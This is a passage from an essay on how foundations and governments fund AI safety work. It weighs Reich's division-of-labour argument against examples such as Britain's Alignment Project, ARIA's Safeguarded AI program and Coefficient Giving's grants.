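Reich's views on timing fit this division of labor. He told an audience of safety researchers that democratic governments lag behind new technology and that this is "a feature, not a bug", because it is unwise to regulate a technology before it has matured and spread. He also said that far too few people were preparing ambitious policies for governments to adopt after an AI catastrophe. That work would suit a foundation, because the plans might go unused for years and a government may not want to say publicly that it expects a disaster.

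However, governments take more risks than the argument suggests. Britain's Alignment Project paid economists and physicists to try ideas that might lead nowhere, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is seeking mathematical guarantees that may be impossible. Governments can support long-term experiments if they assign them to an agency that expects some to fail. They are less reliable at sustaining their support. The Alignment Project had no second round in 2026, and the American center lost two directors that year.

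Donors haven't always been especially patient. Many of Coefficient Giving's grants last one to three years, and the foundation has a team planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. If that happens, being able to wait decades will be of little use. In the recent cases, donors' main advantage over governments was speed. For example, Coefficient Giving approved Resolution's grant in six weeks.

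Resolution also complicates Reich's idea that governments expand what foundations have tried. Here, researchers moved from a public institute to a donor-funded nonprofit, and a foundation could pay for expansion more easily than the state could.

Reich's argument works best when foundations run fairly small trials and governments have the money to expand them, so it is also harder to apply to the largest donor, Coefficient Giving. In 2026 Coefficient Giving expects to commit about ten times the combined annual budgets of the British institute and the American center. Neither body could take over more than a small part of what Coefficient Giving funds without a much larger budget.
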